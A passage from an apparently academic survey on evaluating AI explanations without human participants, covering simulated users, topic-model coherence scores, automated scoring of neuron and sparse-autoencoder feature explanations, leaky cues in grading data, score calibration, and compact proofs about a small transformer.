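Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of tasks with people and in up to 77.8 percent with simulators. It did better with most general-purpose simulators than with people because the simulators were too easy to serve. They gave more details at the start and rarely got angry. GPT-4o was polite in 49 percent of its messages, compared with 15.3 percent for people. Only 1 percent of its messages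 were short, compared with 29 percent of people's.

Simulators were also more generous when rating the conversation. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as much more human-like than people did and was more willing to use it again, although it was slightly stricter in judging whether the agent had completed the task. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. Prompting GPT-5 mini to behave more like the people in the study improved some behaviours but lowered its overall resemblance score from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

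In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for retail tasks. Simulated customers used polite phrases in 39.2 percent of their messages, compared with 19.9 percent for people, and asked questions about twice as often. Changing only the simulator moved the agent's success rate from 67.0 to 75.9 percent.

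Simulators overestimated the agent's success on some tasks and underestimated it on others. On tasks where the agent had succeeded in 60 percent of simulated runs, it succeeded with 39.0 percent of American participants. On tasks where it had always failed with simulators, it succeeded with 30.8 percent. Part of the second gap may be an artefact, because the researchers sorted the tasks by the results of only five simulated runs, and the agent would succeed on a sixth run of some tasks it had failed five times. That can't easily explain the first gap. The average gap between simulated and real success rates was also larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English (20.3 points) than for speakers of Standard American English (11.7 points).

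Zhou and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to other settings, and reading an explanation is a different task from returning a purchase. But their results are a reason to check whether simulators are also unusually patient readers. In the apartment experiments, people who saw the pricing equation were less likely to correct its mistake about the three-bathroom apartment, perhaps because they overlooked the bathrooms. A simulator that took in every line of the prompt might correct the mistake, and a designer who relied on it would then miss the equation's harmful effect on people. Repeating the apartment experiments with simulators would show whether this happens.

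### Can the rankings be right when the scores are wrong?

Supporters of simulated users argue that researchers usually want to know which explanation is better, not exactly how well people would score. Kenny and colleagues compare a simulator to a pair of badly calibrated thermometers, which can still show which of two rooms is warmer. If a simulator overrates every explanation by ten points, the order stays the same. The order is safe whenever:

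|simulator's error on A − simulator's error on B| < |people's score with A − people's score with B|

In the blood-alcohol study, people's scores with the two kinds of explanation differed by 2.2 points. A simulator that overrated the causal explanation by three points more than the other would reverse their order. Errors can easily differ this much between explanations. An explanation that teaches a layperson what a physician does may help people a great deal while giving a language model no new information.

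Agreement between simulators is weaker evidence than it seems that a language model can take a person's place. Three of the simulators that Poché and colleagues used in 2026 gave the same answer about 85 percent of the time, but simulators that take the same shortcut will also agree. A test can also rank methods that don't really differ. Among ten ways of weighting words, LIME ranked first, yet none of the 45 differences between pairs of methods was statistically significant. Larger simulated samples don't solve this. Kenny and colleagues found that 100 simulated responses recovered 93.4 percent of a model's comparisons, but they checked these against the same model's ranking on the full data, not people's.

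Evidence from outside explanation research partly supports using a language model in place of people. In Kirk, Liu and colleagues' *PRISM-X* (2026), 530 people from 52 countries compared four chatbots, and GPT-4o then simulated each person in the same experiment. The simulated users reproduced the overall ranking of the chatbots, but they matched individual judgments much less well than people's own consistency would allow.

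False alarms are a bigger problem. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a comparison with 156 randomly selected human studies, in which language models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81 percent of the main effects. They also produced significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that were not significant in people. The two maximums may come from different models, and some of the human studies may have been too small to detect a real effect. But if one model had both rates, a significant result from it would be almost useless as evidence, because it would appear about as often when the human result was not significant as when it was.

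Simulated users are therefore better suited to discarding weak explanations than to approving good ones, and they can do even that only when the explanations are very different and the simulator can't solve the task alone. Kenny and colleagues suggest using them to choose a shortlist of explanations to test on people. Researchers can also use the people's answers to correct the larger simulated test statistically. They would still have to ask people about confidence, where simulators matched people worst.

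## Can the parts of a network be scored for interpretability without people?

A simulated user predicts the answers of a whole model, but many researchers also want to work out what each part of the model responds to. A part may be a single unit, often called a neuron, or a feature that a sparse autoencoder has extracted. Each part has an activation, a number that is high when the part responds strongly to a word or an image.

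Networks have far too many parts for people to examine them all. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) estimated that testing the roughly 7,000 units of GoogLeNet, a small image network, would take more than 200,000 answers from people and cost about $25,000. A sparse autoencoder can have millions of features. Researchers have therefore looked for scores that a computer can calculate, and have checked them against people's answers on a small sample of parts. This approach began with a method for sorting documents and was later applied to neural networks.

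### The word that does not belong

A topic model finds themes in a collection of documents without anyone naming the themes first. Each topic gives every word in the collection a probability, and the model treats each document as a mixture of topics. An analyst reads a topic's most probable words and infers the theme. In one model of *New York Times* articles, a topic's top words were "artist", "exhibition", "gallery", "museum" and "painting".

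Researchers used to compare topic models mainly by held-out likelihood. They fitted a model to most of the documents and calculated the probability it assigned to the words in the rest. This measures statistical fit but not whether people can make sense of the topics.

Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, tested the topics on people with an intruder test. They took a topic's five most probable words and added an intruder, a word that was improbable in that topic but probable in another. The second condition kept people from spotting the intruder just because it was rare. Eight online workers saw the six words in random order and picked the one that did not belong. Most people quickly pick "apple" out of dog, cat, horse, apple, pig and cow, but with car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue and Zaire they can only guess. The score for a topic is:

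model precision = number of people who chose the intruder ÷ number of people who answered

Guessing gives a precision of about 1/6, or 0.17. One topic had the top words "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight workers chose "taxis" as the intruder, although the model had put it in the topic. At most one worker found the real intruder, so the precision was no higher than 0.125.

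Chang and colleagues compared three kinds of topic model, with 50, 100 or 150 topics each, on newspaper articles and on Wikipedia. The correlated topic model usually had the best held-out likelihood but did worst in the tests with people. More generally, precision tended to fall as likelihood rose, so choosing a model by its likelihood would often have led to less readable topics.

The correlated model's low score may be partly due to the test. Chang and colleagues suggest that because this model is designed to find topics that are related to one another, a word taken from a different topic may still fit quite well. The correlated model also generally did worse than the others in their second test, in which people read a document's title and opening sentences and picked out the one topic of four that a model had not assigned to it.

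### A formula in place of people

The words of a clear topic tend to occur near one another in ordinary text, and a computer can count how often they do. The standard measure for a pair of words is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

NPMI = log( P(both words) ÷ (P(first word) × P(second word)) ) ÷ ( −log P(both words) )

The probabilities come from a large reference collection such as Wikipedia. P(both words) is the share of short stretches of text, often ten words long, that contain both words. Suppose "farm" and "rice" each appear in 1 stretch in 100 and appear together in 1 in 1,000. That is ten times as often as expected by chance, so with base-10 logarithms the NPMI is 1 ÷ 3, or 0.33. Words that appear together only as often as expected by chance get 0, and words that never appear apart get 1. A topic's coherence is the sum or average of the values for all pairs of its top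 words.

Lau, Newman and Baldwin (2014), in *Machine Reading Tea Leaves*, compared this formula with human judgments of the topics from the 2009 experiment. When they averaged over all the topics in a model, coherence correlated with people's ratings at 0.90 on Wikipedia topics and 0.98 on news topics. They also trained a program to pick the intruder word from co-occurrence counts. Its average score for each model correlated with people's at 0.95 on Wikipedia and 0.91 on news.

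These correlations cover only nine topic models per collection, and averaging over 50 or more topics hides many mistakes. For single topics, the program's scores correlated with people's at between 0.55 and 0.65, while the scores from two random halves of the human judges correlated at about 0.75. The program was therefore a good guide to which of these models was more readable overall and a fair guide to any one topic.

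Developers of topic models then largely stopped asking people. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, examined 40 papers on topic models built from neural networks. All 40 claimed better coherence than earlier models, but none had evaluated it systematically with people. Nobody had checked whether the formula worked for neural topic models.

Hoyle and colleagues compared coherence scores with people's judgments of topics from one older model and two neural ones, all tuned on the same text in the same way. At least 15 people judged each topic. A neural model called D-VAE clearly had the highest coherence, and the older model came second. People found the intruders in D-VAE's topics more often, but they rated the older model's topics higher. Across single topics, the coherence score NPMI correlated with people's answers at only 0.27 to 0.48, depending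 on the task and the text. One person's scores correlated with the other judges' scores at 0.75 on average.

To see what this would mean for a developer, the researchers repeatedly drew two random sets of 50 topics and treated them as competing models. Of the significant differences that NPMI found between the sets, 31 to 48 percent did not appear in people's judgments. Even with the best variant of the best formula, about a fifth did not.

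One cause was that the formula gives high scores to obscure words that always appear together. A D-VAE topic made of stock-market abbreviations ("inc 6mo earns otc rev qtr 9mo nyse outst dec") had an NPMI of 0.56, but people rated it 1.6 out of 3. A topic with "medicaid", "medicare", "hospitals", "welfare", "uninsured" and "patients" had an NPMI of only 0.13, but people rated it 2.8 and nearly all of them found the intruder. Participants knew the words in about 70 percent of cases for D-VAE and over 90 percent for the other two models. Hoyle and colleagues also suspect that neural models can get high coherence scores without explaining the documents well, because the word representations they learn are closely related to co-occurrence counts.

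The human test could also miss topics that make sense. Only 23 percent of people found the intruder in a topic with "bedroom", "bath", "taxes", "kitchen" and "broker", although these words are typical of the newspaper's property listings. An analyst who knew the newspaper would probably have recognised the topic. A part that online workers can't name may still be clear to its intended reader, and a formula fitted to the workers' answers would reproduce their mistake.

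### Units that respond to images

For an image network, the intruder test becomes a choice between two images. In the 2023 experiment, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel showed people nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly. Participants had to pick which of two new images would activate the unit more, so random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. If the strong examples are all striped and the weak ones are not, a striped new image is more likely to be the right answer than an unstriped one.

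More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine networks, and about 76,000 answers passed the quality checks. Around 30 people judged each unit. They answered correctly about 80 percent of the time when the examples were natural images, and less often when the examples were synthetic images generated to activate the unit. None of the newer and larger networks was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old.

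The 80 percent accuracy overstates how well people understood the unit, because the two new images were the most extreme ones available. When the researchers used slightly less extreme images, from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, accuracy dropped sharply, and with the synthetic examples it fell close to chance. People had grasped what activated the unit most strongly but understood much less about its other behavior.

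Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, then replaced the participants with an existing program, DreamSim, which rates how alike two images look and whose developers had tuned it to human judgments. For each new image, they calculate a lean:

lean = average similarity to the strong examples − average similarity to the weak examples

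The probability that the machine chooses correctly is then:

*p* = σ( α × (lean of the strongly activating image − lean of the weakly activating image) )

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and the constant α sets how far a given difference moves *p* from one half. If the striped image has a lean of 0.3 and the other has a lean of −0.2, the difference is 0.5 and *p* is above one half. If both images lean equally, the difference is 0 and *p* is one half, the same as guessing. The machine interpretability score is the average of *p* over 20 such pairs for the same unit. The researchers had to fit only α, using 5 percent of the units that people had judged.

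For single units, the score's correlation with people's accuracy was 0.80. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that no score could reach a correlation above about 0.82, because 30 right-or-wrong answers per unit give a noisy measure of accuracy. When scores and accuracies were averaged over each network, the correlation was 0.98.

They next tested the score on units that nobody had judged, which developers of topic models had neglected to do. In GoogLeNet and another network, ResNet-50, they picked the 42 units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, and tested 236 new participants on them. People did best on the units with the highest scores, worse on the randomly chosen units from the earlier experiment, and worst on those with the lowest. The correlation between the score and people's performance was 0.85 (0.81 for ranks). Choosing units from the two ends of the scale makes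 a high correlation easier to get, so the earlier 0.80 is a better guide to an ordinary unit. But they computed the scores before any participant saw the units, so the correlation cannot be merely the result of fitting the score to old answers.

The researchers then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks, which would have cost over a billion dollars with people. Networks that classified images more accurately tended to have less interpretable units, with a correlation of about −0.5. However, people had checked the score on only nine networks, and the same kind of extension went wrong with coherence.

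A later experiment with people gives some support to the broad finding. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), 377 participants gave 13,400 answers about six networks, predicting where in a new image a feature would respond and describing what it represented. General-purpose networks such as CLIP and DINOv3 were consistently harder to understand than networks of the same size trained on labelled images. The study found no correlation between interpretability and performance on any benchmark. With six networks, however, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.8 to reach significance, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one like that among the 835.

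A score can also overrate how well people understand a unit, because a program may detect patterns that people miss. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes computed measures of how clear a unit's examples are, how similar two units are, and whether a unit mixes several concepts. These measures often outperformed the participants in the experiments meant to validate them. That is an advantage if the goal is to describe the network rather than to find out whether people understand a unit.

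### Scoring the explanation of a feature

A unit in a language model responds to text, and a common way to explain it is a short phrase such as "words about going back". The score then has to say how good the phrase is. In 2023, OpenAI had GPT-4 write explanations for all 307,200 neurons of a version of GPT-2 (OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*), and introduced a score based on predicting activations. A second model, the simulator, reads only the explanation and a passage and predicts how strongly the neuron will respond to each token, which is a word or part of a word. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and the true activations:

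*r* = Σ(*a* − mean of *a*)(*p* − mean of *p*) ÷ √( Σ(*a* − mean of *a*)² × Σ(*p* − mean of *p*)² )

Here *a* is the true activation of a token, *p* is the predicted one, and the sums run over all tokens. Take an invented neuron that responds to words about going back, and two simulators that have read different explanations of it:

| Token | True activation | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|---|
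| They | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| were | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| forced | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| to | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| retreat | 9 | 10 | 0 |

The true activations have a mean of 2 and simulator A's predictions a mean of 3. The top of the fraction is 6 + 6 − 2 + 6 + 49 = 65. The two sums of squares are 62 and 80, so *r* = 65 ÷ √4,960 = 0.92. Simulator A's prediction for "forced" was too high, but its overall pattern was right. Simulator B predicted a response one token too early, and its score is −20 ÷ √4,960, or −0.28. Doubling all of a simulator's predictions would not change its score, because correlation does not depend on scale.

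Scores on real neurons are much lower than 0.92. GPT-4's explanations and simulations averaged 0.16 on a sample of 400 neurons from OpenAI's release. OpenAI reported that GPT-4's explanations were worse than people's.

Predicting a number for every token is slow, and most of the numbers are zero. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, therefore proposed cheaper tests with yes-or-no answers, designed for the features of sparse autoencoders. Their software first runs the model on 10 million tokens of text and records where each feature is active. It then shows 40 short passages that activated a feature to a language model, which writes an explanation, at a cost of about $200 per million features. A language model then grades the explanation in one of several ways:

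- In detection, the grader reads a passage and says whether the feature is active anywhere in it. Simulator B's explanation might pass, because it picks the right passage and only the wrong word.
- In fuzzing, the passage has some tokens marked, and the grader says whether the marks are in the right places. Of the new tests, this is the closest to predicting activations.

Fuzzing and detection can disagree in a useful way. Suppose a feature responds to the word "to" only before a verb of retreat, but the explanation is just "the word *to*". In fuzzing, the marks fall on "to" in active passages and mostly on other words in inactive ones, so the grader does well. In detection, nearly every passage contains "to", so the grader answers "yes" to almost all of them and scores no better than chance.

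Researchers usually report balanced accuracy, the average of the grader's accuracy on active passages and its accuracy on inactive ones. A grader that always answers "yes" gets (1 + 0) ÷ 2, or 0.5, no matter how many passages are active.

The explanation also depends on which passages the language model is given. If it gets only the passages that activated the feature most, it tends to write a precise explanation that fails on weaker activations. If it gets a broad sample, it may write one so general that it explains little.

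All these tests measure what a feature responds to, which may differ from how it affects the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model write words associated with reputation, though the text that activates it has no simple description. To score such features, they force the feature on while the model writes, then measure how much more probable a grader finds the explanation after reading that text than after reading the model's ordinary text. They compare features only at the same strength of intervention, because a strong enough intervention makes any model produce text that is easy to describe.

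### Finding the odd passage without an explanation

When a feature gets a low score, the feature may lack a clear meaning, the explanation may be poor, or the grader may have made mistakes. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) avoids the need for an explanation by returning to the intruder test. A reader sees five passages of 32 tokens. Four activate the feature to a similar degree, with the active tokens highlighted. The fifth does not activate it and has random tokens highlighted. The reader tries to pick the odd one out, and random guessing is right 20 percent of the time.

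In a test on 56 features from sparse autoencoders trained on a small language model, people found the intruder 65 percent of the time, and 78 percent when the passages activated the feature most strongly. A third of the features scored above 80 percent, and one in seven scored below 30 percent. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores on the same test ranked the features much as people's did, with a rank correlation of 0.85. Claude mostly did a little worse than people, which suggests that it was not relying on patterns too subtle for people to notice.

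The human judges were the researchers, who had designed the test and knew what features usually look like. Their 65 percent is therefore weak evidence of how a newcomer would do, and Claude's agreement with them is only agreement with two specialists. The judges also saw only 10 to 20 sets of passages for most features. With ten sets and a true accuracy of 65 percent, the standard error is √(0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 10), or about 15 points, so the score for any one feature is rough. On a smaller set of 40 features, with three to five sets each, the two human judges' scores correlated at 0.87 with each other, and Claude's correlated at 0.86 with one judge's and 0.69 with the other's.

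The choice of machine also matters. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest language model tested, found the intruder only 27 percent of the time, and its scores had a correlation of 0.64 with people's. A method that needed even less computation used a small program to measure how similar the passages were, and its scores had a correlation of 0.48 with people's.

### Similar scores for trained and random networks

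A good score is supposed to mean that researchers have found something the network learned. A simple way to check is to score a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on five versions of each model:

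- the ordinary trained model
- a model with every parameter replaced by random noise of the same average size and spread
- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each token at the network's entrance and exit
- the model as it was before training began
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random numbers in place of each token, so that the same word looked different every time

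The researchers picked 100 features at random from each autoencoder. Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation of each feature and graded the explanations by fuzzing. The researchers measured the result with the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the grader rates a correctly marked passage higher than an incorrectly marked one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

For the largest model, the curves for the trained and random networks overlapped, and only the control was near chance. Other common measures of a sparse autoencoder, such as how accurately it reconstructs the network's activity, were also more similar between the trained and random networks than between either and the control. The gap in fuzzing scores between trained and random networks was wider for the smaller models, and earlier work on a single-layer language model found that scores distinguished the two.

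The explanations of the random networks' features were probably correct. A random network still turns the same word into similar numbers each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature that responds only to "bank". A language model describes this feature correctly, and the grader confirms the description. A person could probably describe it easily too. In the control, no word has a stable representation for a feature to respond to.

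Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens. A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight has 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, where researchers expect more abstract features. In the random models, it tended to be lower and did not rise in this way.

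Fuzzing therefore measured, as intended, whether a feature is easy to describe. A high average score is not evidence that an autoencoder has uncovered the network's learned computation. Similarly, in tests with images, the units of an untrained ResNet-50 already had machine interpretability scores above chance, apparently because many responded to colour. Those scores rose steeply in the first round of training, however, so they did distinguish the trained network from the untrained one. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely testing a randomised network and comparing the scores. If a trained network averages 0.80 and its randomised version 0.78, a researcher should attribute little of the 0.80 to learning.

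### A rule that ignored the explanation

A random network tests what we can infer about a model from its score. The score can also be misleading if the way a program prepares the passages gives away the answer. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, October 2026) examines fuzzing results stored on Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues features and their explanations. The paper covers 500 random features of a small GPT-2 model and 1,001 grading runs, nearly all by Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B.

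A typical run has 20 active passages and 5 inactive ones. The software cuts each active passage to 17 tokens around the point where the feature responds most strongly, so the peak is on the middle (ninth) token in 91.3 percent of them, and that token is almost always marked. The software also marks tokens in the inactive passages, but almost never the ninth.

Chen wrote a rule that answers "yes" if the ninth token is marked and "no" otherwise. It reads neither the explanation nor the text. Its balanced accuracy was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read both.

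The 0.979 is less certain because Neuronpedia did not store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the software's code and had to infer which version had run. If the marks on inactive passages were instead scattered at random, the rule would average 0.880, and its advantage over the language models would no longer be statistically reliable. A second rule, which only counts marks, avoids most of this doubt and had a balanced accuracy of 0.969. Inactive passages had 3.6 marks on average and active ones 1.9, because the software used a looser definition of an active token when deciding how many marks to put on inactive passages.

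Other software had different flaws. In a newer set of runs for a Gemma model, the passages were longer and the peak could be anywhere. The middle-token rule fell to 0.552 on this set, but a rule that counts marks scored 0.981, while the language models scored 0.794. The set has only 27 runs on 12 features. The current version of delphi, software for the tests that Paulo and colleagues introduced, always marks the same position in inactive passages, and a rule that checks this position scored 0.978. Delphi also takes 10 of its 50 active test passages from those it showed to the model that wrote the explanation.

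OpenAI's data for predicting activations had a related problem. The file lists each neuron's five most activating passages first. A rule that predicts a response throughout those five passages and none elsewhere had a correlation of 0.227, higher than GPT-4's 0.160. GPT-4 could not have used the order of the passages because it did not see it. Chen chose the rule after seeing the data, which somewhat inflates its score.

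The marks can be fixed with a little arithmetic. Let *D* be the largest possible difference between how often active and inactive passages show any given kind of marking. Then for every rule that looks only at the marks:

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ × (1 + *D*)

If 98 percent of active passages have the middle token marked and only 2 percent of inactive ones do, *D* is at least 0.96, and a rule that uses only the marks can reach 0.98. If the marks follow the same pattern on inactive passages as on active ones, *D* is 0 and no such rule can beat 0.5. Software could make the patterns match by copying the marks of a random active passage onto each inactive one. Chen worked out this remedy but did not build or test it.

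### Did the graders use the cue?

A cue in the passages does no harm if the graders ignore it, and Chen's own evidence suggests that they mostly did. For three graders on 50 features, Chen looked at the 16 passages per grader where the middle-token rule gave the wrong answer. Eleven were active passages with the middle token unmarked, and the graders correctly accepted 9, 9 and 10 of them. The other five were inactive passages with the middle token marked, and all three graders rejected every one. Graders relying on the cue would have given the opposite answers. Sixteen passages are too few to rule out some reliance, though, and the graders scored higher on features where counting marks also worked well. They may have used the count, or some features may be easier for everyone.

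Chen then removed the cue by testing 49 features on new 64-token passages of ordinary web text, cut at random points so that the peak could be anywhere. Predicting a response at the middle token now gave a correlation of 0.003, and the best fixed position, chosen with hindsight, gave 0.015. On these passages, Chen gave graders shuffled explanations, each written for a different feature, to test whether the graders used the explanation at all.

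| Grader | Correlation with the real explanation | Correlation with a shuffled explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.331 | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.194 | 0.019 |

Jev is a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. Its score fell almost to zero with the wrong explanation, so nearly all of it must have come from the real one. Llama's score fell almost as far. This is the same check as giving people another item's explanation, but it costs far less with machines.

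Chen proposes counting a score as evidence about an explanation only if it passes two tests on the same passages. It must be higher than the score of the best rule that doesn't use the explanation, and it must fall to that rule's level or below when the explanation is shuffled. Jev failed the first test on the original stored passages, where its average correlation was 0.478, while predicting a response at the middle token gave about 0.72. A small model that Chen trained on the stored passages without explanations reached 83 percent of the score of the same model trained with explanations.

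The correlation can hide where a grader's skill lies because it combines knowing which passages activate a neuron with knowing which tokens within a passage do. On OpenAI's 400 neurons, Jev scored 0.197 and GPT-4 scored 0.160, but of Jev's lead of about 0.037, about 0.027 came from distinguishing between passages and only 0.010 from distinguishing between tokens within them. Reporting the within-passage part separately would help researchers who want to know whether an explanation identifies the right words.

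It is still unclear whether the cue has misled anyone about which features are easiest to explain. Jev's scores were lower on the clean passages than on the stored ones for 44 of the 49 features, but the clean passages were also longer and had a different mix of active and inactive text. The order of the features stayed similar, with a rank correlation of 0.73. A test that Chen had fixed in advance did not find that the cue had reordered them. When Chen later tried the test on artificial rankings, it detected harm every time only when the cue made up at least about 70 percent of the score, so it could have missed a smaller distortion.

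## What makes a model readable to another machine?

In the tests so far, machines mostly took the place of people, but sometimes a machine is the intended reader. Software may act on a model's score, a verifier program may check a proof about the model, and an AI agent may answer questions from the model's printed text. Each needs something different from the model, so researchers have developed a separate kind of test for each.

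### Software that acts on a score

Suppose the estate agency adds a model that scores each listing from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be mispriced. The listing program withholds any listing that scores 0.8 or more. The agency then retrains the model on newer sales and compares the two versions on 1,000 listings for which it already knows whether they are mispriced.

| Listings | Actually mispriced | Score before retraining | Score after retraining |
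|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 70 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

If a score above 0.5 counts as a verdict of "mispriced", both versions are right on 90 + 70 + 720 = 880 listings, or 88 percent, so an accuracy check would show no difference. But the program used to withhold 100 listings, 10 of them fairly priced, and it now withholds 200, 40 of them fairly priced, although nobody changed the program or its threshold.

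The retrained model has lost its calibration. A model is calibrated if its scores match how often the event happens, so that 70 percent of the listings scored 0.70 really are mispriced. A common measure of the mismatch sorts cases into groups with similar scores and averages the gaps:

expected calibration error = sum over groups of (share of cases in the group × |average score − observed frequency|)

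The old version's error is 0, and the new version's is 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.15 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.06. Two-thirds of the new version's error comes from the 800 low-scoring listings, where the gap doesn't affect what the program does. The gap that doubled the number of withheld listings contributes only 0.015. A tester should therefore also count the actions the program takes at its real threshold.

*A Practical Framework for Flaky Failure Triage in Distributed Database Continuous Integration* (2026) gives similar evidence from software that sorts failures in database testing. An uncalibrated model with a fixed threshold had a calibration error of 0.337 and a decision cost of 765.4 on later data. With the same threshold on a different workload, the calibration error was almost the same, at 0.336, but the decision cost was 60 percent higher, at 1,224.5. The workloads may have contained different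 numbers of failures, which would account for some of the rise. Calibrating the scores generally made the threshold safer to reuse, but no calibration method was best everywhere.

The usual fix is to recalibrate, using cases with known outcomes to convert each raw score into the observed frequency of the outcome among cases with that score. For the agency, 0.95 becomes 0.90, 0.85 becomes 0.70 and 0.05 becomes 0.10, and the program withholds 100 listings again. The conversion never reverses the order of two scores, so the ranking of the listings stays the same. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) does this with loan data, refitting the conversion in each period from the previous period's outcomes, and treats full retraining as the more resource-intensive alternative.

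Scores can also lose their calibration when nobody touches the model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the example of a content filter that faces a wave of hostile material six months after launch. The share of unsafe content rises to 35 percent, but the filter's probabilities still reflect the earlier share and are now too low. Suppose the share of mispriced listings doubles from 24 to 48 percent, and that mispriced and fair listings each look the same as before. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not, and they change as follows:

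new odds = old odds × (new overall odds ÷ old overall odds)

For a listing that the old model scored 0.70, the odds rise from 2.33 to 2.33 × (0.923 ÷ 0.316) = 6.8, a probability of 87 percent. The program should now withhold such listings, but the old model still scores them 0.70.

Security software constantly faces this problem, because attackers change their methods and nobody knows what share of future traffic will be malicious. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) therefore ties scores to the false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases that reach the threshold. For the agency, this rate is calculated only from the 760 fairly priced listings, so the number of mispriced listings doesn't affect it. The rate was 10 / 760 = 1.3 percent before retraining and 40 / 760 = 5.3 percent after it.

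Berlin's method converts the raw scores of every new release so that 1 in 100 harmless cases scores 0.3 or higher, 1 in 1,000 scores 0.5 or higher, and 1 in 10,000 scores 0.7 or higher. Several programs can then use the same score with different thresholds, for example to block, alert or escalate. For a fraud detector tested on a public set of card transactions, the 1-in-1,000 threshold was a raw score of 0.0207 and the 1-in-10,000 threshold was 0.9993, so the raw scores would have been very hard to use. After conversion, 0.1005 percent of harmless transactions in fresh data scored 0.5 or higher; the target was 0.1 percent.

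That test used one detector, not a series of retrained ones. The method also needs a lot of data, because estimating a false-positive rate *p* to within a fraction *r* of its value takes about 4 ÷ (*r*² × *p*) harmless cases. For a rate of 0.1 percent, estimated to within a quarter of its value, that is about 64,000 cases. The program also can't infer from a false-positive rate how likely a withheld listing is to be mispriced. An agency that wants to weigh how harmful each mistake would be needs calibrated probabilities, and has to keep updating them.

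### Proofs that a program can check

The listing program can use a score without an explanation of how the model produced it, but such an explanation greatly helps a verifier that must guarantee something about every possible input.

Suppose the agency wants to guarantee that its price equation never gives a negative price for flats of 30 to 120 square metres with one to three bathrooms and an age of up to 60 years. A program could try all 91 × 3 × 61 = 16,653 combinations of whole numbers. Or someone could point out that the price rises with area and bathrooms and falls with age, so the smallest, oldest flat with one bathroom must be the cheapest. The program then needs to check only the signs of the three multipliers and calculate one price, 90,000 + 15,000 − 60,000 = 45,000 euros. This proof is far shorter, but writing it requires knowing how the equation works. Someone who knew only that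 bathrooms never lower the price would have to assume they add nothing, and could guarantee only a minimum of 30,000 euros, which is correct but looser.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied this idea to a small transformer, the type of network behind chatbots. It receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The researchers trained 151 such networks, whose average accuracy was 99.92 percent, and built their proofs in four steps:

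1. They worked out how the network finds the largest number. It weights each of the four numbers by size, with the weight growing about 3.4 times for each step up, and copies the most heavily weighted number to the output. The order of the numbers hardly matters.
2. They turned these facts into shortcuts. For example, they proved that if a network of this design is right on certain simple sequences, with at most three different numbers, it is also right on the more varied sequences built from them.
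3. They wrote a program that takes a network's parameters and returns a minimum accuracy, and proved mathematically that the minimum holds for any network of this design.
4. They ran the program on each trained network. The record of the run makes up nearly all of the proof, so the number of calculations approximates the proof's length.

Wherever the explanation left something out, the program assumed the worst case. The table shows four of the 102 strategies.

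| What the proof uses | Approximate calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it tries every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Only sequences with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treats all numbers well below the largest alike | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, but ignores which parts of the network barely vary | 2 million | 34.9% |

Length or tightness alone would be a poor measure of understanding. Trying every input gives a perfect guarantee with no understanding, and a proof that the accuracy is at least 0 percent takes no work. An explanation is useful to the verifier if it shortens the proof without loosening the guarantee much. The proofs in the last two rows are the same length, but one uses an extra fact about the network and guarantees twice the accuracy. Gross and colleagues also found that, among proofs of the same type, the guarantee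 was tighter for networks whose weighting depended more purely on size, which matches the explanation. So the guarantee reflects how faithful the explanation is, at least in these networks.

This test is hard to pass because it assumes the worst case. Each part of a network differs slightly from any simple description of it, but in practice these small errors mostly don't add up. Unless the explanation accounts for this, the verifier has to assume that they add up as badly as possible. In one attempt, the assumed error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless.

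### Rival explanations and larger networks

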